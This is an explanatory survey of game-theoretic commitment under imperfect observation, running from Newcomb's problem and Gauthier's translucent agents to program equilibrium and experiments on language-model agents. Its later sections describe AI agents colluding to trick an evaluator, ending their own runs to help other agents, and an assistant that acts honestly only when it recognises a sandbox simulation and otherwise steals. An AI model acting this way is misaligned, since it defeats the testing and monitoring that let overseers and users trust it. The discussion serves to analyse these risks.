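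Weber also considers agents who are not neutral towards risk. He says the equilibrium is still unique if the agent is risk-averse, but this seems to be a mistake. For any p between about 0.05% and 3.2%, an agent whose utility is the square root of the money it receives prefers one box if it expects the predictor to have filled it and both boxes if it expects an empty one. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so there are two equilibria. A risk-seeking agent can have the opposite preferences, so that it wants to do whatever the predictor did not expect. Weber shows that the predictor then can't guarantee perfect forecasts without threats that it would not want to carry out.

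A two-boxer can accept most of this. EPFL's *Newcomb's Paradox Resolved! Paper to appear in Theory and Decision* (2016), the announcement from Weber's university, describes the predictor "as if he were able to change the contents" of the box after the agent has chosen. An agent that thinks there is even a 0.1% chance of this has an ordinary causal reason to take one box. The usual rules say that the contents cannot change, so an agent that fully believes them sets p to zero and takes both boxes. Weber's model may explain why real people one-box, since few would be 99.9% sure that a stranger with such a record was not cheating. But it does not help settle the dispute between causal and evidential theorists.

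His paper also uses "commitment" differently, to mean the predictor's commitment to the contents of the box rather than the agent's commitment to a choice. The agent does well when the predictor is *not* fully committed.

### Binding for causal theorists

Bagwell's argument applies even if the agent can bind itself before the forecast and the predictor receives some evidence of the binding. The predictor may not act on that evidence, so binding may not raise the chance of getting the million by enough to justify giving up $1,000. The argument doesn't affect whether an agent that arrives unbound should take both boxes, because the dominance argument holds for any predictor that has already acted.

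This matters most to causal decision theorists, who rely on early binding to explain how a rational agent could get the million. *Pre-Commitment*, an article on the internet forum LessWrong, says that a commitment secures the million as long as it is "legible to Omega" (the predictor). Bagwell's argument shows that legibility is not enough if the predictor may misread the commitment. Schwarz claims that an agent should bind itself if it can, but this holds only if the predictor's prior allows evidence of the commitment to change its prediction.

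Neal argues that causal theorists can justify one-boxing without any early commitment. In his view, nearly perfect forecasts would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If simulated thoughts are conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. The simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, so she has a causal reason to take one box. If she cares only about what the real person wins, a chance of about one in a thousand that she is the simulation is enough to justify one-boxing. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, Neal finds that she may do best to randomise.

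Even here, the simulation's choice matters only if the predictor acts on it. If the predictor were certain what the participant would do and thought its simulation was slightly faulty, it would have no reason to act on the simulation's choice.

### Forecasts that track the decision procedure

Evidential decision theorists can justify one-boxing even if the agent did nothing in advance, because they treat its choice as evidence of what the predictor did. But in the pure equilibrium of Bagwell's argument, the predictor always leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that knows this learns nothing from its own choice, so under evidential decision theory it should take both boxes.

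Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reject both older theories. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results, counting every place where something computes or models that function. Their analogy is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but the answers agree. Similarly, a predictor with a good model of the agent will forecast whatever the agent's procedure outputs. An imperfect model weakens the link between the forecast and the decision but does not remove it. On this view, the agent doesn't need to bind itself or signal that it has, because it acts as it would have committed itself to act.

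Yudkowsky and Soares support this by comparing Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often although smoking does them no harm. A causal theorist would gladly accept, before the forecast, a binding commitment to one-box, but would refuse one to give up smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a predictor and a lesion must differ in some way that matters to the decision, and they identify that difference as the predictor's model of the agent.

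However, a predictor may have such a model and give it no weight. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the agent's decision function as an input to the predictor's function, but an input may hardly ever change a function's output. This is true of the predictor's function in Bagwell's pure equilibrium, where a commitment to one-box would be as useless as a commitment not to smoke.

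Whether this troubles functional theorists depends on where the predictor's prior comes from. Bagwell's proof tests an equilibrium by changing the leader's action while holding the follower's plan fixed. If the predictor became certain of two-boxing by working out what this agent's procedure recommends, functional theorists would reject the test, on the grounds that the predictor would have had a different prior if the procedure had recommended one-boxing. But if the prior comes from statistics about people who reason differently, it does not depend on this agent's procedure. The agent can then influence the forecast only through the noisy signal, and functional decision theory faces the same difficulty as the commitment explanation. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) studies a predictor that applies Bayes' rule to data it has collected, which is closer to this second case than Yudkowsky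 and Soares's calculators are.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that agents who follow functional decision theory get more of what they want. Schwarz answers with a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which agents disposed to two-box do better than those disposed to one-box. He finds it no more far-fetched or unfair than Newcomb's original problem. A disposition to one-box is profitable only if the agent is likely to meet predictors that reward it. Bagwell's argument implies that those predictors must also be willing to believe that the agent has it.

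### One-boxing as Stackelberg competition

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) describe the disagreement in the same economic terms as Bagwell's game. Two-boxers treat their relation to the predictor as Cournot competition, in which each side takes the other's move as given. One-boxers treat it as Stackelberg competition with the past, assuming that if they had chosen differently, the predictor would have anticipated it and acted differently. The paper considers both groups rational. Neither believes that a choice can cause a past event, but they disagree about whether the forecast would have been different if they had chosen differently.

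*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) likewise traces the recommendations to one-box and to two-box to incompatible models of how choice and forecast are related. Neal reads one of these models as making choice and forecast statistically independent, and objects that this leaves out the predictor's skill, which defines the problem. In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, however, choice and forecast are independent and the predictor is always right.

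Fourny and colleagues develop the one-boxer's assumption into a solution for games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. The players assume that their reasoning is completely transparent to one another, and that each would have predicted the other correctly whatever the other had done. The solution then exists and is unique, and no other outcome is better for every player. Fourny and colleagues intend it to explain behaviour such as keeping a promise after the other side has performed.

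The transparency assumption excludes the errors that Bagwell introduced, so his theorem does not contradict theirs, but it does make the Stackelberg reading harder to extend to a nearly perfect predictor. The one-boxer's argument requires that, if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen it. That holds for a mechanical predictor with a 1% error rate, but not for the strategic predictor in the favourable mixed equilibrium, which has the same 99% record but would have filled the box 99.9% of the time even if she had taken both.

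## Dispositions that others can partly read

An agent that cannot bind itself may still be disposed to keep its word, and others may be able to tell. Since the 1980s, philosophers and economists have used this idea to explain how being honest could benefit an agent. But facial expressions and manner can be misleading, so the observer again has to decide how much weight to give the evidence.

### Gauthier's translucent agents

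In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that a rational person can accept moral constraints. His difficulty was that economists equate rationality with maximising one's own utility, and in many situations everyone ends up worse off if each person does that. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
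| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two defectors therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for him given what he expects the other player to do, so here he defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects to do better that way than if neither player cooperated. She doesn't exploit a partner she expects to cooperate, but she won't knowingly let a defector exploit her.

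If everyone's disposition were transparent, constrained maximisers would get 2 from each other and 1 from everyone else, while straightforward maximisers would never get more than 1. If dispositions were completely hidden, a straightforward maximiser could exploit anyone willing to cooperate. Gauthier thinks real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

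Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she takes him for her own kind and he exploits her with probability q. In all other cases both defect. The expected payoffs are then

constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq.

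The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they are exploited. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, the ratio must exceed two. Other payoffs change these numbers, but the condition is still a minimum for p/q.

Suppose people's faces misrepresent their disposition 20% of the time, and both partners know what both faces show. Two constrained maximisers cooperate only if both look honest, so p is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one only if both look honest, so q is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The ratio of p to q is 4, and constrained maximisation is advantageous if more than a third of the population practises it.

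The probabilities p and q, which Gauthier takes as given, depend on how people respond to the evidence, and by Bagwell's reasoning that depends on their prior beliefs. A constrained maximiser gets 2 if she and her partner both cooperate, 0 if he exploits her, and 1 if neither cooperates, so she should cooperate only if she thinks he is more likely than not to do the same. When faces mislead 20% of the time, she should trust a partner who looks honest only if r is above 20%. If r is above 80%, even a partner who looks dishonest is more likely than not to be honest, so she cooperates with everybody and both p and q rise to 1.

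The table applies this to the example. Each cell gives the constrained maximiser's expected payoff first.

| Share of constrained maximisers | With p and q fixed | With p and q set by Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.92, 1.03 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.04, 1.08 | 1.04, 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.24, 1.16 | 1.24, 1.16 |
| 90% | 1.56, 1.29 | 1.80, 2.80 |

At 90% the result reverses. Constrained maximisers are so common that they stop reading faces, and the few straightforward maximisers exploit nearly everyone they meet.

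If the disposition with the higher payoff spreads, a share of constrained maximisers that starts above a third moves towards 80% and stays there. Straightforward maximisers are then as common as misleading faces, just as the leader in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium deviates as often as the signal is wrong. A share that starts between 20% and a third falls until nobody trusts anybody and both dispositions have the same payoff.

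Faces also have to be fairly reliable. With these payoffs, if faces mislead more than about 29% of the time, constrained maximisers do not do better at any share of the population. They would have to be so common to have an advantage that they would no longer look at faces.

An older objection is that once a constrained maximiser's partner has decided to trust her, she would get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Gauthier answered that she rationally chose a disposition and the act follows from it. But this helps only if the disposition holds her to the act, which is Schelling's first condition for a commitment. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing rational cooperators as constrained maximisers.

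### Emotions as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank suggested that certain tastes might hold people to their promises and also show on their faces. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) points out that a blush may give away a lie, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage when trust matters. The paper models how such tastes could develop. Harrington (1989) published a comment on it under the same title, and Frank replied.

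Frank extended the idea in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. According to Collins's summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt stops people from cheating even when it would be in their interest, and anger makes them punish a cheat however much it harms them. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Frank's example of two friends who are thinking of opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books, and each could easily cheat the other. They can go ahead if each believes the other would feel too guilty to cheat.

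The same article contrasts this with a remedy of Schelling's. A kidnapper's victim who wants to promise her silence could confess to a terrible crime, so that she and the kidnapper could each betray the other, but few victims have such a crime to confess. Emotions work without this arrangement, but only if the other person can see them.

*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory is a version of constrained maximisation, and examines how much of it holds if one rejects the underlying game theory. But the objection that a trusted person would still gain by defecting seems less damaging to Frank than to Gauthier. If guilt is worse for someone than losing $1, she prefers $2 with a clear conscience to $3 without one, so she can cooperate and still maximise her own utility. Others may still be unable to tell her from someone who feels no guilt.

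### Paying to check for cheats

Reading people takes effort. According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Frank argued that people would evolve to scrutinize others more closely when meeting a cheat does them more harm. His account also explains why honest people and cheats can coexist, and a small model with the payoffs above shows how. The numbers are illustrative and not Frank's.

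Suppose an honest person can pay $0.10 to find out for certain whether a partner is a cheat. If he is, she refuses to deal with him, and both get $1. If she doesn't check, she cooperates. Checking saves her $1 whenever the partner is a cheat, so it is worth the fee if more than 10% of the population are cheats.

- If fewer than 10% are cheats, no honest person checks. A cheat then gets $3 from every honest partner, so cheats do better than honest people and become more common.
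- If more than 10% are cheats (but honest people are not very rare), every honest person checks. Cheats get only $1 from anyone, so they do worse than honest people and become less common.
- At exactly 10%, honest people don't mind whether they check. If about 56% of them do, honest people and cheats both average $1.80, and neither group grows.

The mixture is stable as long as people change their checking habits faster than the population changes its dispositions. The same logic applies in Várdy's game, where the follower gives up some payoff to look only because the leader sometimes deviates. This population could not become completely honest, because people would stop checking before the last cheats had gone.

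The share of cheats in this model doesn't depend on how much they gain from cheating. If a cheat got $10 from an honest partner instead of $3, the share would stay at 10%, but 90% of honest people would check instead of 56%. If being cheated left an honest person $2 worse off than refusing to deal, instead of $1, the share would fall to 5%. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) reaches the same conclusion about people who pretend to be something they are not. How many do so in equilibrium depends on how much their targets care about catching them, not on the mimics' own preferences. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry can be rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide.

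The model has another equilibrium, in which honesty brings no advantage. If fewer than 10% of people are honest, checking potential partners is not worthwhile because it rarely finds an honest one. Honest people then refuse to deal with anyone and get $1, the same as cheats. A few honest people in a population of cheats could not prosper unless they met each other more often than they would by chance. The model is therefore better at explaining how honesty could last than how it began.

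A more basic worry among biologists is that cheats might learn to look honest. They call a gene a green beard if it gives its bearers both a visible mark and a tendency to help others with the mark. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, make the usual objection to green beards against Frank's theory. Any mutation that let cheats give the signal as easily as honest people do would spread, and the signal would lose its meaning. Frank's defenders can reply that a single emotion produces both the expression and the behaviour, so a cheat cannot show one without the other. This would limit faking without ruling it out, since actors can cry on demand. Experiments are needed to show how much people can hide.

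### How well strangers read each other

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993 with 99 participants who had not met before. They talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the first table, in dollars. They could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. Each participant predicted what the other two would do.

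Participants cooperated in about 74% of their decisions. Their predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and their predictions of defection were right 57% of the time, although only 26% of decisions were defections. They could clearly tell something about each other, but their predictions were right about 76% of the time overall, only slightly more often than if they had predicted cooperation for everybody, which would have been right 74% of the time.

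These figures also allow a rough test of Gauthier's condition. They imply that participants expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. If two cooperators have to recognise each other before they cooperate, as in the example with faces, p/q is 89/60, or about 1.5. With 74% cooperators, the condition requires about 2.4. So although this experiment best supports Frank's claim that people can read each other, it does not show that they do so well enough for Gauthier's disposition to benefit those who have it. Most participants cooperated anyway, presumably for reasons other than the chance of being recognised.

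Later studies generally found a smaller effect. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined three new experiments with three earlier ones, including Frank's. In all six, people talked for 10 to 30 minutes before a game they knew was coming, so defectors had a reason to seem cooperative. Across the experiments, the estimated odds that a participant predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for people who cooperated as for people who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). An odds ratio of 1 would mean that predictions had no connection with behaviour.

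Results varied widely between studies. The three new ones gave odds ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00. The study with the ratio of 0.90, which showed no sign of accuracy, had the largest groups, of three or four people. That fits Frank's suggestion that people need a proper conversation to judge each other, but a single null result is weak evidence. It is also unclear whether acquaintance helps. In an earlier study by Jeannette Brosig, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly, but in the first of the new experiments, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

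Manson and colleagues found that students who learned of the game only after their conversation predicted each other's decisions about as well as chance. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, supposedly for a study of small talk, and then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The students correctly guessed 109 of the 206 decisions made towards them, and chance would have given 108. Guessing that everyone would cooperate would have been right 66% of the time. People who watched the conversations on video did little better than the students.

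The two kinds of experiment test different abilities. When people know about the game, they can discuss it and make promises, so the observer has to spot a lie. Manson and colleagues tested whether cheats can be recognised before there is anything to lie about, which is closer to reading a general disposition. Their students also made their own choices before guessing what their partners would do, and 87% of the guesses matched the choice the student had just made towards that partner. Some students may therefore have guessed in a way that justified their own choice instead of trying to predict their partner's.

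One finding supports the worry about faking. When students had acted the same way towards two people, they were more likely to expect cooperation from the one who scored higher on a measure of callous and manipulative traits. Manson and colleagues think that such people may be charming. If so, some of the people who feel the least guilt also give the most reassuring signals.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

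The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which a hitchhiker's survival depends on his disposition to keep promises. A driver finds him in the desert and is willing to take him to town if he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is safe, he has no selfish reason to pay. If he knows he won't pay and can't lie convincingly, the driver leaves him behind.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the payment is $1,000, being left behind is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. They do not say what the driver believes before she looks at him. If the trip costs her $200 and she cares only about money, she takes anyone she thinks is more than 20% likely to pay.

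By Bayes' rule, an honest face multiplies the odds that the hitchhiker will pay by 99, and a dishonest face divides them by 99. If 50% of hitchhikers pay, the driver takes only those who look honest. If 98% pay, a hitchhiker with a dishonest face still has about a 33% chance of paying, so she takes everyone. If only 0.1% pay, an honest face raises the probability to only about 9%, so she takes no one.

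The table gives these limits for two drivers and two trip costs. The second driver reads faces as well as Frank's participants did in 1993, so judging a face honest multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, and judging it dishonest divides them by about 3.7.

| Driver's skill | Cost of the trip | Takes no one if the share who pay is below | Takes everyone if the share who pay is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
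| 99% accuracy | $200 | 0.25% | 96% |
| 99% accuracy | $800 | 3.9% | 99.7% |
| As in the 1993 experiment | $200 | 14% | 48% |
| As in the 1993 experiment | $800 | 73% | 94% |

The driver uses a hitchhiker's face to decide only when the share of hitchhikers who pay is between the two limits, and being someone who pays helps a hitchhiker only in that range. The range covers almost every population for a driver with exceptional skill at reading faces, but about a third of the possible shares for a driver with ordinary skill and a cheap trip. If 74% of hitchhikers paid, the same share as cooperated in the experiment, the driver with ordinary skill would take everybody when the trip cost her $200, including those who meant to cheat her. She would be more careful if the trip cost more. At $800, she would barely be willing to take people who looked honest and would leave the others.

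If hitchhikers could choose their disposition, the skilled driver's accuracy would work against her, as it does for the strategic predictor in Newcomb's problem. If the trip costs the driver $200 and, say, half of hitchhikers pay, being a payer raises the chance of rescue from 1% to 99%, which is well worth $1,000. More people would become payers until their share reached 96%. At that point the driver would leave behind only about one in a thousand of those who looked dishonest, just enough to make being a payer worth the $1,000.

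Under functional decision theory, the hitchhiker should pay once he is in town, because the driver's forecast depended on what he would decide there. This reason applies only if the driver would have left him behind had he looked dishonest. If she takes everyone because most other people pay, his decision makes no difference to his rescue, and he should keep the $1,000 even under functional decision theory.

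## AI agents whose commitments can be checked only in part

Parfit's driver has to judge the hitchhiker's disposition from his face. If the hitchhiker were a computer program, she could in principle read the code that decides whether he pays. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied players whose code others can read, and companies now deploy AI agents that deal with one another on behalf of their users. But many of these agents run on language models, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads a short program, so others usually know them only in part.

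### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium. Each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his programs, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, two copies of this program cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so the first player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although both players would defect if they chose their actions directly. Each player is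 both leader and follower, because each player's program commits that player and also responds to the other's commitment.

Tennenholtz's programs never misread each other. Suppose instead that each comparison of code gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Any signal can then follow any choice of program, which is Bagwell's condition of full support, so one might expect cooperation to disappear. It doesn't. Two copies average 2 − ε each, while a player who switches to a program that always defects averages 1 + 2ε. Cooperation remains an equilibrium in pure strategies up to an error rate of one third. (This calculation is not from a published paper.)

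Bagwell's argument fails here because each player's way of responding to the signal is also visible. In his game, the follower can ignore the signal without the leader knowing. In the program game, a player can ignore the signal only by submitting different code, which the other program will probably detect. This holds only if the code each program reads is the code that will run, and nobody can change it afterwards.

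Comparing code for an exact match is a crude test, because a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy that differs only in a comment (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). Other programs look for a proof of what the opponent will do. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

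Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has already found one. They relied on a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. DupocBot's code guarantees that if there is a short enough proof that it cooperates with its copy, it will find the proof and cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof exists.

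A sound formal system never proves a false statement, but a program may find no proof of a true one. The outcome can then depend on what the program does without a proof. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. When it meets DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates, neither finds a proof, so CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. In another of their pairings, DupocBot's opponent cooperates only because its own proof search fails. Whether DupocBot can find a short enough proof of that failure depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it can't, it defects even though its opponent cooperates.

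Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 5%, two such programs go through an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates outright, and each level then copies the cooperation. With three players, a program that doesn't cooperate outright has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the number of simulations tends to grow without end.

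### Knowing only how alike two agents are

An agent may have much less information about another agent than that agent's code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, assume that each agent sees a single number, possibly noisy, that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. In their main example, each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference is at most that threshold. The reported difference is the true difference between the two thresholds plus random noise.

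Suppose the noise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the true difference rises to 0.1, so its own agent cooperates 80% of the time and the other agent 90% of the time. The player gains 0.2 from defecting more often but loses 0.3 because the other agent also defects more often, so its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

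As with noisy comparisons of code, full cooperation is still possible in pure strategies because an agent that changes how it responds to the signal also changes the signal. The amount of noise makes no difference in this example. If the noise ranged from 0 to 100, both players would set their thresholds at 100 and still cooperate every time.

The shape of the noise can matter more than its size. Suppose mutual cooperation gives only 2 and exploitation gives 3, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the noise has a single peak and no upper or lower bound, both agents choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and it is no higher than the peak. With normally distributed noise, each agent therefore cooperates at most half the time, even if the noise is tiny. An agent that lowers a high threshold hardly affects the other's behavior at first, because extreme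 reports are rare. Its own cut-off moves twice as far, into the range where most reports fall, so it gains more from defecting more often than it loses from the other agent's response.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, players can reach any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Full access to each other's code would allow no further outcomes. Reaching such an outcome by learning is harder. When the researchers randomly initialized two learning agents and trained each in turn to do as well as possible against the other, the agents generally ended up defecting. Agents first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partly cooperative equilibria.

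### When a change of behaviour leaves no trace

Duclaux and colleagues study partial knowledge more generally. In their model, each program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. They prove that this knowledge does not help sustain cooperation if both players have "undetectable deviations", meaning that each player could replace any program it submits with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. The pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as if neither program had any information about the other.

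The result resembles Bagwell's, but the reason is different. In his game, the signal is informative, but the follower chooses to ignore it. Here, the signal may reveal a great deal about the program and still provide no information about its action. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, in which the opponent sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs. A program can pass every test and do anything on other inputs, so testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish tests from real use.

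Simulations with eight simple programs, including DupocBot, varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. Each program cooperated if it was sufficiently likely to be facing an opponent it would want to cooperate with. When the required probability was 80% and programs learned about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium led to mutual defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough when programs required only a 50% probability, but programs that required certainty needed complete information.

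These exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unsettled assumption about how long some of the proofs are. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears when programs know a lot about each other, but no longer at a single threshold.

Cooperation among agents may also harm everyone else. Some safety methods use one AI system to monitor or argue against another, and these fail if the two collude. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that AI agents at OpenAI worked together to trick an evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. They suggest that designers may need to limit what agents can learn about one another.

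### Paying to simulate the other agent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a case in which only one player can examine the other, and has to pay to do it. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage them. If the assistant is honest, it earns a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble could instruct it to take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so she doesn't use the assistant, and neither she nor Bobble gains anything.

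Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant in a sandbox and learn exactly what it will do. In one equilibrium, Bobble gives dishonest instructions 7% of the time, and Alice runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant without simulating it. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. There is still another equilibrium, in which Alice expects dishonesty and walks away without simulating.

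As in the mixed equilibrium of Várdy's game, the price of the simulation affects how often Bobble cheats but not how often Alice runs it. A mistake made without running the simulation would cost Alice $100,000, so Bobble cheats 7% of the time when the price is $7,000. If the price were $14,000, Alice would still run the simulation five times in six, and Bobble would cheat 14% of the time. Above $20,000, the arrangement would be worth nothing to her.

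Both players gain from simulation here, whereas the follower in Várdy's game with Bagwell's payoffs would rather not be able to look. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulating lowers the simulating player's payoff by little enough, it makes possible an outcome that both players prefer whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, but one of them would protect the profits with a password that the other could learn by simulation. The partner with the password then refuses to start the business.

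These results assume that the agent can't tell a simulation from reality, which Kovařík and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the risk that Bobble supplies fake code or changes the code later. The figures below for the effect of recognition are not theirs. Suppose Bobble can instruct the assistant to behave honestly whenever it recognises a simulation and to steal otherwise, and that the assistant never mistakes real use for a simulation.

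| Simulations the assistant recognises | Alice simulates | Bobble cheats | Alice's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% of the time | 7.0% of the time | $16,250 |
| 10% | 93% | 7.8% | $15,278 |
| 15% | 98% | 8.2% | $14,706 |
| More than 17% | Never | Whenever Alice might trust it | 0 |

It hardly matters if the assistant occasionally recognises a simulation, because Alice can simulate more often. But once it recognises more than one simulation in six, Bobble does better by cheating even if Alice always simulates. The limit is low because successful theft is worth six times as much to Bobble as honest work.

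### Disclosure with conditions attached

An agent may also have private information that it would share only on certain terms. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) let players commit to programs that determine both their actions and what information they reveal, depending on the other players' programs. Players can withhold their private information but can't fake it.

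In one example, two countries are close to war over some territory. The second country's army may be strong or weak, and the first has to decide how much territory to offer. Inspectors could establish the army's strength, but they would also learn where the second country is most vulnerable, and the first country could then attack there. If the second country is strong, it may therefore refuse inspection, even though this leads to a war that harms both sides. Conditional disclosure would let it admit the inspectors only if the first country has bound itself not to exploit what they learn.

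DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what the others could hold it to, given its private information, including those in which no player could gain without another losing. The result requires players to read one another's commitments perfectly. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that agents may have incompatible ways of making commitments.

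### What language models do with the evidence

Language models can write and read programs, so researchers have begun to test whether they can play such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models to predict from each program's code whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

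The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. One smaller model got 40% right when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step first. All the models were worse at predicting programs that act partly at random. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably read code better.

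Commitment could still be valuable in Bagwell's game at an error rate of 12%, because the limit there is 25%. But the overall error rate combines the model's mistakes about cooperative programs with its mistakes about uncooperative ones, and the two have different consequences. Predicting a program's behaviour towards a fixed partner is also easier than predicting what it will do after it has read the predictor's code.

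Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Reading code seems to have offered some protection, although each pairing had only ten runs.

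In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, an older one, defected nearly every time.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, cooperated more as similarity rose, and always cooperated once it reached 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven decisions out of ten, then cooperated less as similarity rose further, until it stopped cooperating. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

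Most of the models' written reasoning was about their own payoff, not the welfare of both players. Many treated the similarity score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues formalize this with a rule in which a player considering a switch assumes that the other will switch too with probability b. With the earlier payoffs, a player who switches from cooperation to defection then expects b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b. Staying with cooperation gives 2, which is better if b is above one half. This is the evidential reasoning behind one-boxing, while GPT-5.4 mini's refusal follows the causal theorist's dominance argument.

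The models were much less sensitive to the score's source. Whether it was based on moral dilemmas or science questions made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were pure noise. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it high.

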